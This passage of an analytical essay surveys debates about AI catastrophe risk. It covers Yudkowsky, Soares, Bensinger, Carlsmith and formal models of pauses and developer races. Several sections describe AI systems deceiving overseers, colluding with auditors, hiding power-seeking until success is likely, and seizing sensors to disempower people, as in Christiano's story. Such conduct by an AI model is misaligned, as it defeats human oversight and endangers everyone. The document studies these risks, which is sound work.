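A now prefers to slow down if B does, and to race only if B races. Joint slowdown and joint racing are now both stable. This is the kind of trap that frustrates Yudkowsky most. With these numbers, each developer will slow down if it thinks the other is at least 40 percent likely to do the same.

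A joint slowdown holds only if the estimated risk from a single racer reaches 50 percent. If the incident had raised that estimate only to 40 percent, racing alone would still have yielded 10.8, more than the 9 from slowing down together. Even at 50 percent, each developer needs some confidence that its rival has drawn the same conclusion from the incident.

### The missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people won't get that kind of confidence until it is too late. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley put students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke,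 even when it made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all saw people who looked calm.

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is worse evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when an alarm rings because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire, and knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

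Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks there will be many signs that AGI is coming, but no signal that gets everyone to agree it is time to act. Even experts at the centre of a field often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Expert forecasts about AI can also depend heavily on wording. In a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues, 352 researchers forecast an even chance of machines outdoing people in 121 years when asked about occupations, but in 44 years when asked about tasks.

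People can also dispute what each impressive result shows. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky adds that leading researchers have set standards that only AGI would meet, such as being able to see for themselves how to build it. He expects them to keep calling the worry premature until very near the end.

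Finally, he argues that people wouldn't respond competently even if a clear sign did arrive, because an institution that is failing badly doesn't become competent after a shock. He calls this the law of continued failure. His example is a country that protects its citizens' bank accounts with only a nine-digit number. If thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, he doesn't expect the country to fix the system, because a country capable of fixing it would never have relied on it.

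The essay's claim that there would be no agreed sign that AGI is close has held up well. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots now can, and experts still disagree widely about how close AGI is. He predicted less accurately what people would feel able to say. By 2023 politicians and the press were discussing AI risk openly, without any alarm of the kind he described.

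The smoke experiment also supports a more hopeful reading than his. Most students who were alone acted on the smoke, so an agency that knows it is responsible for acting may also act on ambiguous evidence. A government can also require companies to report accidents before everyone agrees on when AGI will arrive. His argument is much stronger against measures that work only if many rivals act together, such as the joint slowdown in the second table.

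### Soares on warning shots

Nate Soares argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) against relying on a warning shot to solve the problem, even though an incident that hurts people is harder to explain away than a chess result. At the time, Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works.

He based his case on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious to study them. In early 2021 he had urged people in his circle to improve government policy on biological risks as a practice run for AI. By October 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". If countries could not agree to ban gain-of-function research even after Covid-19, he reasoned, they would not agree on AI. The research often depends on public money, and he thought only a handful of scientists really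 wanted it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

Soares considered two replies. One was that AI may need only small and simple government measures, an argument he said he didn't really understand. The other was that his allies were still junior and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy with this, but thought anyone relying on it has to explain why sensible advisers will be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

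Some readers doubted that the practice run had been a fair test. One asked which campaigns people had actually run. Another, who had worked in Britain during the pandemic, thought that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. If the effort was small, its failure is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a serious one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that governments can fail at an easy task and still manage a harder one because they are large and varied. This gave him perhaps 10 percent hope for sane government action on AI. Other readers suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was a harder task that governments had handled fairly well. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. This would explain many successful bans but give little hope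 for AI, which a great many people want. It would also make the failure to restrict gain-of-function research more puzzling, if Soares is right that so few people want it.

A critic listed cases in which the US government had acted firmly on a threat, such as the millennium bug and asteroid tracking. A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than anything governments have achieved. That reply depends more on how hard alignment is than on how governments behave.

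Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, hoped that a warning shot would persuade AI companies to take the risk seriously and adopt particular safety methods. They had never expected warning shots to work mainly through governments. A company can make some of these changes alone, for example by moving staff to safety research. The payoffs in the tables become an obstacle when safety requires the company to give up its lead.

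Two other readers estimated the odds. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot unlikely, but estimated that if one came, there was an 80 percent chance people would put more resources into alignment and be more careful about advancing AI, and then a 70 percent chance that this would be enough, which gives 56 percent overall. Habryka doubted the 80 percent and offered to bet against it. Eli Lifland considered a world that was heading for catastrophe and gave a 50 percent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready for a warning shot, 35 percent that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and 5 percent that the plan would change the outcome, which gives a little under 1 percent overall. Larsen and Lifland answered slightly different questions, and both were guessing, but the gap between their results shows how much can depend on beliefs about what people do after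 a warning.

### Whether the theory predicts anything

These causes are broad enough to explain almost any failure after it has happened. Yudkowsky, for example, classes cognitive bias as an information problem because anyone who notices the bias still has to convince the decision-maker of it, and he admits that this is a sleight of hand.

He also has a character in *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* raise the objection. Some of the blame in the formula case falls on the American voting system, which wastes votes for small parties. European countries with proportional voting have serious political problems too, so the character asks what the theory predicts. The economist replies that different systems fail in different ways, and that where small parties can win seats, new ideas, good or bad, get a public hearing sooner. This is a real prediction, but it concerns what politicians discuss much more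 than which problems they solve.

Yudkowsky also suggests a check against lazy cynicism, warning that a person who finds failure everywhere is as good as blind. In the formula case, some parents drove for hours every month to collect the fish-oil formula from Boston, which is evidence against the explanation that parents don't care much about newborn babies.

Medical problems that hospitals later fixed are a better test of this view. Infections from the tubes doctors insert into large veins once killed about 60,000 Americans a year. A five-item checklist could cut these infections by half or more, but for years most hospitals didn't use it. By 2015, some had adopted such precautions, and infections had fallen by 43 percent. A new law that tied federal payments to lower infection rates probably helped.

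Anaesthetists improved even more. Their patients' death rate barely changed for over two decades, then fell to about a hundredth of its old level after the profession adopted strict safety standards. Patients often sued anaesthetists, and an anaesthetist who had ignored the standards was much more likely to lose. In both cases, the people who could fix the problem began to face consequences for not fixing it, and they improved, as the first cause predicts. These successes also count against the law of continued failure, since hospitals and anaesthetists had tolerated avoidable deaths for years before they changed.

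Under the theory, AI developers' behaviour should improve after a warning if they have to pay for the harm they cause and inspectors can check their claims. It should change little if neither condition holds. The theory is much less useful for predicting whether or when legislators will create those conditions. For example, Yudkowsky could not have used the three causes to predict that the FDA would approve the fish-oil formula in 2018.

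### The mistake about Japan

Yudkowsky also claims that a careful outsider can sometimes tell that an institution is failing. One of his two main examples is the Bank of Japan, which he believed had cost the country trillions of dollars by printing too little money. He took this view from economics bloggers, especially Scott Sumner. In 2013 the bank's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began printing far more money. Yudkowsky wrote that the economy, which had been trending downward, then grew by 2.3 percent after adjusting for inflation.

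Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official data. Apart from the slump after the financial crisis, the Japanese economy had not been shrinking before 2013. It grew by about 2 percent that year, but he could see no clear change in the trend. The new policy's effect on unemployment was also hard to detect. The Bank of Japan was aiming for 2 percent inflation, but there was no substantial, lasting rise in inflation until 2022. Barnett attributed a jump in prices in April 2014 to a rise in sales tax.

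The correction doesn't prove that the old policy was right, and Barnett had no strong disagreement with Sumner's general view. Japan's working-age population was shrinking, so steady growth may have been an achievement. Since inflation stayed low, the bank may never have loosened its policy enough to test the theory. But Yudkowsky was wrong to present the case as one in which events had proved him right.

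Neither the three causes nor the formula case depends on Japan. The correction undermines Yudkowsky's claim that outsiders can reliably spot institutional failure, and his confidence about how large such failures are. This matters for AI because pessimists usually judge governments and companies from outside. Economists measure Japan's output every quarter, and a careful writer still misread it four years later. Nobody has comparable figures for how well AI developers manage catastrophic risk.

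Even in Yudkowsky's account, the Bank of Japan eventually changed course. It had resisted expert criticism for years, but it gave way to outside political pressure after Shinzo Abe campaigned on monetary policy and won an election.

### What MIRI's later writing keeps and changes

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still expect warnings to be unclear. They recall that in about 2010 some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity's response as "a collective shrug".

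People who hold this view also think a shock rarely makes an unprepared institution competent. NASA recovered from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 because its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire's probable cause and redesign the craft. AI developers can't trace a system's bad behaviour this way, so they retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare. On this account, AI companies may learn little from a warning shot even if they take it seriously.

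Yudkowsky and Soares add that people may draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. An AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to create a deadly virus, companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against the next one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also warns that a severe pandemic could leave governments too busy with the emergency to regulate AI, while AI development continued at nearly the same pace.

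They have slightly softened their earlier verdict on gain-of-function research. They write that it continues largely unrestricted around the world, but add in a note that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. That is more than the "approximately nothing" of 2022, but far short of the international ban Soares had used as his test.

The larger change is in what they think a warning could achieve. In 2022 Soares was mainly arguing against hope in governments. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky write that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, if people in government were ready to use it. Their precedent is the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and took the opportunity. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore want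 governments to prepare now, and insist that humanity can still choose to stop. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes a similar argument and says that almost nobody is working on what to do when one comes.

However, preparation helps every side. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, as an example of a shock that changed institutions. The United States responded quickly and on a huge scale, founding NASA and spending heavily on science to overtake its rival. If the first great AI shock is a rival country's sudden lead, the people with a plan ready may be those who want to develop AI faster.

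## How a belief about institutions changes what takeoff speed implies

Schubert and Yudkowsky disagree about how well people respond to dangers they can see. A simple formula helps to work out what each view implies at each takeoff speed:

risk = d × (1 − w × a × s)

Here d is the chance of catastrophe if nobody deliberately tries to prevent it, w is the chance that people see the danger in time, a is the chance that governments and AI developers then act, and s is the chance that their action is enough. Multiplying w, a and s gives the chance of an adequate response. In the formula, such a response removes the danger completely. The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented.

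Suppose d is 50 percent and s is 80 percent. Let w be 90 percent in a slow takeoff, where weaker systems go wrong in public for years, and 30 percent in a fast one. Someone who trusts institutions might put a at 80 percent, and someone who distrusts them might put it at 10 percent.

| | Slow takeoff (w = 0.9) | Fast takeoff (w = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts institutions (a = 0.8)** | 21% | 40% |
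| **Distrusts institutions (a = 0.1)** | 46% | 49% |

The person who trusts institutions considers a slow takeoff about half as dangerous as a fast one, while the person who distrusts them considers the two almost equally dangerous. With these values, the difference in risk between a fast and a slow takeoff is always 24 percentage points times *a*, because a warning helps only to the extent that people act on it.

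Distrust of institutions raises the estimate of risk from 21 to 46 percent, which can explain why someone who expects a slow takeoff is still worried. But it can't explain why anyone would think a slow takeoff is more dangerous than a fast one, because a warning that everybody ignores leaves the risk unchanged.

To reach that conclusion, a person needs another premise, such as that a slow takeoff gives more developers time to build dangerous systems. If this adds an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe to the slow case, the distrustful person's estimate rises from 46 to about 52 percent, above the 49 percent for a fast takeoff. The trusting person's estimate rises from 21 to 29 percent, still well below their 40 percent for a fast takeoff. The two speeds are equally dangerous when a is about 25 percent. Two people can therefore agree that a slow takeoff brings extra hazards and still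 disagree about which speed is safer, because one of them expects institutions to act on the warning.

Estimating each probability in the formula separately can give the wrong answer. The value of s should be the chance that action is enough in the cases where institutions do act, and institutions that act may also be better at choosing what to do. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be good or bad. Good ones act 90 percent of the time and choose well 90 percent of the time, while for bad ones both figures are 10 percent. Each figure averages 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives a 25 percent chance that institutions act well on a warning. The true chance is 41 percent, because the institutions that act are usually the good ones. In a slow takeoff with d at 50 percent, the mistake raises the estimated risk from 32 to 39 percent.

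### Two routes to fast-takeoff optimism

The easiest way to be calm about a fast takeoff is to think that d is low. If alignment is easy enough that d is 10 percent, someone who distrusts institutions would put the risk in a fast takeoff at about 10 percent, and someone who trusts them would put it at about 8 percent.

Someone who keeps d at 50 percent but is optimistic about a fast takeoff has to believe that people will respond well despite the speed. Trusting institutions to act isn't enough, because 70 percent of the time they don't see the danger soon enough. Even if they always acted when they saw it, the risk would still be 38 percent. The optimist also has to raise w, perhaps because companies and officials learned what to look for from weaker systems before the takeoff began. If w is 70 percent and a is 90 percent, the risk falls to about 25 percent, which is still high but close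 to the trusting person's estimate for a slow takeoff.

### The 2023 exchange about society and doom

In 2023 three people argued publicly about how much the case for AI catastrophe depends on beliefs about society. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had published ten reasons he expected AGI to end in ruin. He collected and answered the responses in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (Bensinger, 2023).

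Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI risk, suspected that MIRI's argument was "almost more about sociology than computer science/security". He thought it assumed that people would react too late, refuse to give up benefits to reduce risk and fail to coordinate, and that the government would be feckless. He suggested this was a large part of why the argument seemed overconfident to people, who generally don't believe anyone can predict sociology.

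Schubert similarly complained that nine of Bensinger's ten reasons were about AI systems, and only one, which Bensinger discussed in less detail, was about how society would respond. Applying his distinction between warnings and predictions, Schubert thought the list worked better as reasons to take the risk seriously than as reasons to expect ruin.

Bensinger replied that he had to discuss the technology first. Nobody can judge whether a response is adequate without knowing what the problem requires. A reader who thinks alignment is easy won't care how few people work on it, and one who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary won't mind that governments haven't limited the size of the AI systems companies may train.

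He also denied having any detailed theory of society. He was quite unsure, for example, whether people would panic and ban many uses of AI. But he thought such a panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or twenty in an amazingly good case, and somebody would still have to solve alignment. He would still expect a catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035.

Schubert saw a tension between being unsure how society will respond and being fairly sure of doom. He thought many people would make this argument:

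1. Whether AI causes doom depends on how society responds.
2. It is uncertain how society will respond.
3. So it is uncertain whether AI will cause doom, and the probability of doom isn't very high.

Bensinger agreed there was a tension, and said this uncertainty was one of his largest reasons for hope. He said an even larger reason might be that nobody knows exactly how hard alignment is, since someone could have a brilliant idea tomorrow. But he thought neither kind of luck was likely. To survive, civilisation would have to do something much harder than it had ever done, or behave very differently than it had before. He argued that people can be confident civilisation won't meet such a large demand, even if they have no idea what it will do instead.

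He compared this with Yudkowsky's answer when the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how governments would respond to AI. Yudkowsky said he had no specific predictions. But he doubted that the United States and China would cooperate deeply on AI before it had caused any disasters, because he was sceptical of any political outcome better than all previous ones.

### When Bensinger's reply succeeds

In the formula, Bensinger's position amounts to a high d and a very low s. Suppose d is 95 percent, s is 5 percent and the takeoff is slow. If institutions are 10 percent likely to act, the risk is about 95 percent. If they are 90 percent likely to act, it is still about 91 percent. A person with these beliefs can be nearly sure of catastrophe while having no idea whether governments will act.

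With s at 80 percent, the same change in a lowers the risk from 88 to 33 percent. Schubert's conclusion follows here because uncertainty about the response produces a lot of uncertainty about the outcome. His first premise is only that doom depends on the response, but the argument works only if the likely responses also differ a great deal in how much they help.

Bensinger's reply is therefore sound if the reader already has good reason to think s is very low. He supports this claim by citing the visible obstacles to alignment and the number of failed attempts to solve it. Barnett would reject the claim because he saw no strong evidence that alignment was too hard for normal regulation, so against someone with his view, the reply assumes the point in dispute.

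It also assumes what is in dispute if s is low only because the speaker expects governments to choose weak measures. That expectation is a belief about institutions, and Moskovitz was right to call such beliefs sociology.

Someone unsure about s can't be as confident as Bensinger. Suppose they keep d at 95 percent, think s is equally likely to be 5 or 80 percent, and give institutions a 50 percent chance of acting. Their estimate for a slow takeoff is then about 77 percent, which is very high but far from certain.

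Bensinger conceded that he needed one assumption about society, that humanity doesn't consistently increase its efforts in proportion to a problem's importance and difficulty. He thought there was already evidence for this, because a world that did so would have started work on alignment early and left itself plenty of time. But if people respond mainly to dangers they can see, as Schubert generally believes, this evidence is weaker than it seems, because we would expect a poor early response whether or not they later do enough.

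### Whether deployment is a social problem

Moskovitz also objected to Bensinger treating the deployment problem as separate from society's response. The deployment problem is how to use powerful AI safely and stop others from using it dangerously. In Moskovitz's view, society's response includes races between companies, pressure on company leaders, regulation, testing norms and decisions to publish AI systems.

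Bensinger accepted that the deployment problem involves claims about society, but he thought they were modest claims that most people would grant. His example was that if fifty random large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one of them would. If each company independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent, so someone can think well of almost every company and still expect a disaster.

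But the chance depends heavily on the number of companies, and falls to 23 percent with five instead of fifty. Licensing, export controls and decisions about publishing AI systems all affect how many companies reach that point, so Bensinger's modest claim about company leaders depends on a stronger claim that nobody will keep the number small. He defends the stronger claim partly on technical grounds, since he expects hardware and software to improve and spread by default, but whether anyone can interrupt that default depends partly on institutions.

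The exchange does not rule out technical difficulty as another explanation for why some people who expect a slow takeoff are pessimistic. Two people who expect a slow takeoff and put the risk near 90 percent may disagree completely about institutions. In the next table, d is 95 percent for both people.

| | Risk now | Risk if institutions were certain to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Distrusts institutions (a = 0.1, s = 0.8)** | 88% | 27% |
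| **Thinks alignment is nearly impossible (a = 0.8, s = 0.05)** | 92% | 91% |

We can tell these people apart by asking what would happen if governments acted, but not by asking how likely catastrophe is. The question has to specify the action, because a pessimist who expects inspections to achieve nothing may still have some hope for a worldwide ban. Bensinger thinks even a twenty-year delay would probably end in catastrophe, which puts him much closer to the bottom row than the top.

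### What models of delay assume

In the formula, a slow takeoff helps only by making people more likely to see the danger in time. It could also raise s by giving researchers more time to find safety methods that work. Several recent models are designed to show when slowing AI reduces risk, and their results depend heavily on what people are assumed to do with the extra time.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single developer that pauses. The systems already in use remain dangerous during the pause, so every month of waiting adds some risk. Meanwhile safety researchers learn things that make all later systems less dangerous. A short pause reduces the total risk only if

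(monthly rate of learning) × (hazard still ahead) > (monthly hazard of waiting)

Hazard is a measure of risk that adds up over time, and a total hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. In Gan's main scenario, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, or a total hazard of 1.386. Researchers learn enough each month to remove about 8 percent of all later hazard. At the start, a month's pause removes about 0.119 of later hazard and adds only 0.002, because the first systems are not very dangerous. By month 16, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the current system is dangerous and little later hazard remains. If researchers learn nothing, a pause adds risk whenever it happens.

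A twelve-month pause at the start cuts the risk in this scenario from 75 to 40 percent. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the rate of learning that would produce them, so the drop isn't a finding about pauses.

The rate is also what Gan and Bensinger would disagree about most. If researchers removed 8 percent of the remaining later hazard every month for twenty years, they would cut it by a factor of about 500 million. Gan doesn't apply the rate for that long. But anyone who thinks twenty years would make little difference must expect researchers to learn far more slowly than that, or to learn things that don't carry over to stronger systems.

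Gan also assumes that the developer obeys the rule, that no rival reacts, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. In the formula, a is 100 percent. Even then, the action may not be enough. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed limit and to delay AI by no more than a year. In the scenario, researchers using all the available computing power would need about 17 months to make the final system safe enough, and they have 30 months. If they learn at less than about 57 percent of the assumed rate, no rule would let the regulator keep both promises.

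Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach nearly the opposite conclusion about technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They argue that faster progress across all sectors usually lowers total risk, because a civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage and gets rich sooner, and richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. The 2025 version adds that the rate of progress that minimises risk may easily be high. Safety comes from months of research in Gan's model and from wealth and better technology in theirs, but in both cases people could spend the time or money on something else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by including "sufficiently extreme policy failures" among their exceptions. Their result also concerns progress in every sector at once, so it doesn't settle whether speeding up AI alone would be safe.

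An early launch may also be the best choice in a model even when it is dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest expected lives. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it. On those figures, launching at once beats never launching unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent. When waiting is an option, he usually recommends a delay of less than ten years. Long delays are unnecessary if safety research is very fast and bring little benefit if it is very slow. A reader who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival has no reason to adopt these launch dates.

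### Models that include rivals

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) focuses on whether anybody will slow down. In its model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all. Each company gains from arriving early but counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. When they race, takeoff takes 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent, compared with 69 months and 6 percent under a common rule that maximises their joint profits.

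The 75 percent is again an assumption, and the companies keep spending 5 percent of their computing power on safety throughout the longer takeoff. A reader who accepts both figures still has to judge how likely the companies are to get such a rule. Someone who thinks the rule is 80 percent likely should put the risk at about 20 percent, and someone who thinks the rule is 10 percent likely should put the risk at about 68 percent. Institutions in this example also determine how long the takeoff lasts, so a belief about their competence is partly a belief about takeoff speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

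Better safety research can make the race faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept their old speed. But they respond by putting more computing power into making AI stronger, and the risk ends up at 66 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises the related worry that selfish developers will accept larger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk.

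Fear of disaster may also slow companies down without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's changes. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. If the risk is low compared with the profits from racing, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep their technology from advancing faster than safety. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

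If that is right, a partly depends on d, because greater danger gives firms a stronger reason to act. However, the firms in the model know how large the risk is. Real developers disagree about it, and a developer that wrongly believes the risk is low will race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

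Trust between rival firms also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low enough, both firms keep going until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if the other did. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting a rival's decision to stop faster usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can backfire, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. The model assumes that the danger comes only from developing the technology, so the danger ends as soon as both firms stop. If existing systems remain dangerous, as they do in Gan's models, stopping achieves less.

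A pause agreed between countries can become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower that agree to stop making AI more capable but keep adding computing power. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need less than six, so inspectors would have to detect the work sooner and monitoring would cost more. With the payoffs Gan assumes, both countries find the agreement worth its cost for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

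## Why some who expect a slow takeoff are pessimistic

In Yudkowsky's basement scenario, AI becomes dangerous too quickly for anyone to stop it. People who expect a slow takeoff to end badly have to explain instead why companies and governments would keep building and using dangerous systems for years despite increasing warnings.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that people could lose control of AI systems that seek power their developers never meant them to have. He thinks this could happen even if AI improves fairly gradually and no single project dominates. He rejects the assumption that an existential catastrophe from AI would require a sudden jump, a single runaway project or a machine that improves itself.

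### Getting used to AI

If experts warn about each new generation of AI and each time nothing terrible happens, people will start to treat the warnings as alarmist. They have some reason to, since every harmless release is evidence that AI is safer than the experts feared.

The public can reasonably become calmer about AI in general just before the riskiest release. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that AI never becomes catastrophic and a 50 percent chance that it does so in one of the next ten generations, each equally likely. The first generation then carries a 5 percent risk. After nine harmless generations, the total remaining risk has fallen from 50 percent to about 9 percent, but all of it falls on the tenth generation, which is therefore nearly twice as risky as the first.

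Researchers can make a similar mistake. A careful team would check its calculations before switching on a machine that might destroy the world. In a slow takeoff, no single step looks that dangerous, so the team may take each one without a full review.

People also check a machine less as it improves. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answers by hand, because a person is much more likely to make a mistake, so most users would never notice if it were occasionally slightly wrong. Officials who rely on an AI adviser that is usually right could likewise miss its errors.

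By the time a serious warning arrives, society may depend on AI too heavily to stop using it. People have abandoned dangerous technologies before, but often when the harm was obvious or they had little to lose. By the time the United States banned DDT, it had brought several bird species, including the bald eagle, close to extinction. Airships were already losing to aeroplanes when the *Hindenburg* burned. South Africa's dismantling of all its nuclear weapons is a better precedent for giving up something valuable, but its economy didn't depend on them.

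Habituation affects only institutions that judge a new system by the record of the old ones. A drug regulator doesn't approve a new medicine because the last ten were safe, and an AI regulator that worked the same way would be hard to make complacent. Dependence is a problem even for competent institutions. A government that shut down the AI running its hospitals and power grid might kill people, so it could be right to hesitate. It could have avoided that position only by keeping backups and trained staff from the start, when they looked like a waste of money.

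Familiarity could also make people stricter. People expect a nuclear power station to have elaborate safety measures, and they might come to expect the same of AI after a serious accident, or once it controls something as vital as the power grid.

### More developers, each with little to lose

A slow takeoff gives latecomers time to catch up. Carlsmith expects that once a few developers can build a dangerous kind of system, more and more developers will gain that ability unless somebody prevents it. Some will be overconfident about their own safety work, and some will care more about profit than about the harm they might do. The developer who releases a dangerous system may be the one who most underestimated the danger. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

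Careless developers may also grow faster, because they spend less on safety and more on making their systems stronger. The least careful developers could then own the most powerful systems, even if nobody else cuts back on safety to keep up. Carlsmith notes that responsible developers may also have more money and talent, which would counter this effect.

Each developer bears only a small part of the risk it creates. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees who each value their life at $10 million. Extinction would cost them $50 billion, but at the same value per life it would cost the world's eight billion people $80 quadrillion. If launching a system would earn the company $5 billion, the launch is worth the risk to the company as long as the chance of extinction is below 10 percent. For the world to benefit on balance from a launch worth $80 trillion to it, that chance would have to be below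 0.1 percent.

Suppose the risk starts at 40 percent and safety research halves it every year. The company can justify launching after about two years, although the world would want it to wait nine. A slow takeoff could provide those nine years, but the extra time doesn't help if somebody launches after two.

The example leaves out employees' concern for their families and countries, so a large organisation may be far more cautious than the example implies. But if cautious organisations wait, smaller groups may reach the same point as computing gets cheaper, though how soon is uncertain. Small groups can already make chemical and biological weapons in principle, yet the few that have used them did limited damage, partly because making a published method work on a large scale takes expertise. The same may be true of advanced AI.

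One developer's success doesn't necessarily end the danger either. An AI that respects human independence might be safe itself but not stop another company from building an unsafe one, and its owners might later change its goals. If a slow takeoff produces many such systems, every new project or modification brings another chance of failure.

Competition can lead companies to act unsafely even when they understand the danger, as in the earlier racing example. It is less clear that it would do so under a competent government. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also compete to be first, yet regulation, lawsuits and market pressure mostly stop them from racing to the bottom on safety. A government can impose such rules at home, but it needs the agreement of other governments to restrain developers elsewhere, and Carlsmith was pessimistic about that.

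### Repairs that hide the fault

When a system visibly misbehaves, its developers usually patch it, for example by monitoring it more closely or changing what they reward in training. Alignment is "hackable" to the extent that such case-by-case fixes are enough.

The most dangerous case is one where ad hoc fixes for alignment problems work on weak AI systems but fail on strong ones. Each successful fix makes people more confident, so they hand over more decisions to AI until a fault appears that they can't fix. If ad hoc fixes worked on all systems, developers could use them to make AI safe. Accidents would keep happening if the fixes never worked, and frightened governments might halt AI development.

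Christiano wrote a story about a takeoff like this. In one incident, an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to produce a glowing quarterly report with no real revenue behind it. People respond by adding sensors and penalising collusion in training, which works for a while. But they are still training systems to make the world look good to human judges. Eventually the systems are so powerful that controlling what the judges see is easier than doing what the judges want. The systems seize the sensors and kill or disempower everyone who might interfere.

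Carlsmith gives a simpler example. Developers who penalise an AI for lying may teach it not to tell lies that they would catch, and it may even learn from the training which lies those are. If a system tells 100 lies a week and training removes only the 90 that its trainers can catch, the trainers will find no more lies, but the system will still tell ten a week.

Competent institutions can make this problem worse. Developers who work hard on early faults prevent accidents that would otherwise grow and might lead the public to demand a ban. The trouble then comes later, when the systems are stronger. Christiano has said that society in his story handles AI more competently than he expects, and that alignment in the story is somewhat harder than he expects. His characters fail because they can't tell a system that has stopped misbehaving from one that has learned to hide it. Even a diligent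 regulator would need a way to tell the difference, and researchers may not find one, however hard they try.

### Carlsmith on warning shots

Carlsmith wants warning shots to come early, while AI systems are weak enough to control and there is time to learn from what went wrong. But he thinks relying on warning shots is overoptimistic, even if AI improves gradually.

One reason for pessimism is that more attention to alignment may not produce a solution. After an incident, governments and companies could put far more money and people into alignment and still find only patches that hide the fault.

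More capable systems may also give fewer warnings. A weak system that seeks power will often do it clumsily and get caught. A stronger one can better predict which attempts its developers will detect, so it may behave well until it has a good chance of succeeding. The number of incidents would then fall whether or not developers had solved the problem, and they might conclude that earlier systems had misbehaved because they weren't clever enough. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the clumsy period might be very short or never happen, because an AI may need much the same understanding to see why power is useful as it needs to avoid getting caught.

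His last reason is that some developers will carry on even when the evidence is clear, because they think the risk is lower or want the rewards more. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. When he wrote in 2021, the problem was still getting worse. He recognises that damage from AI could be more sudden and easier to trace to its source, both of which should make it easier to act.

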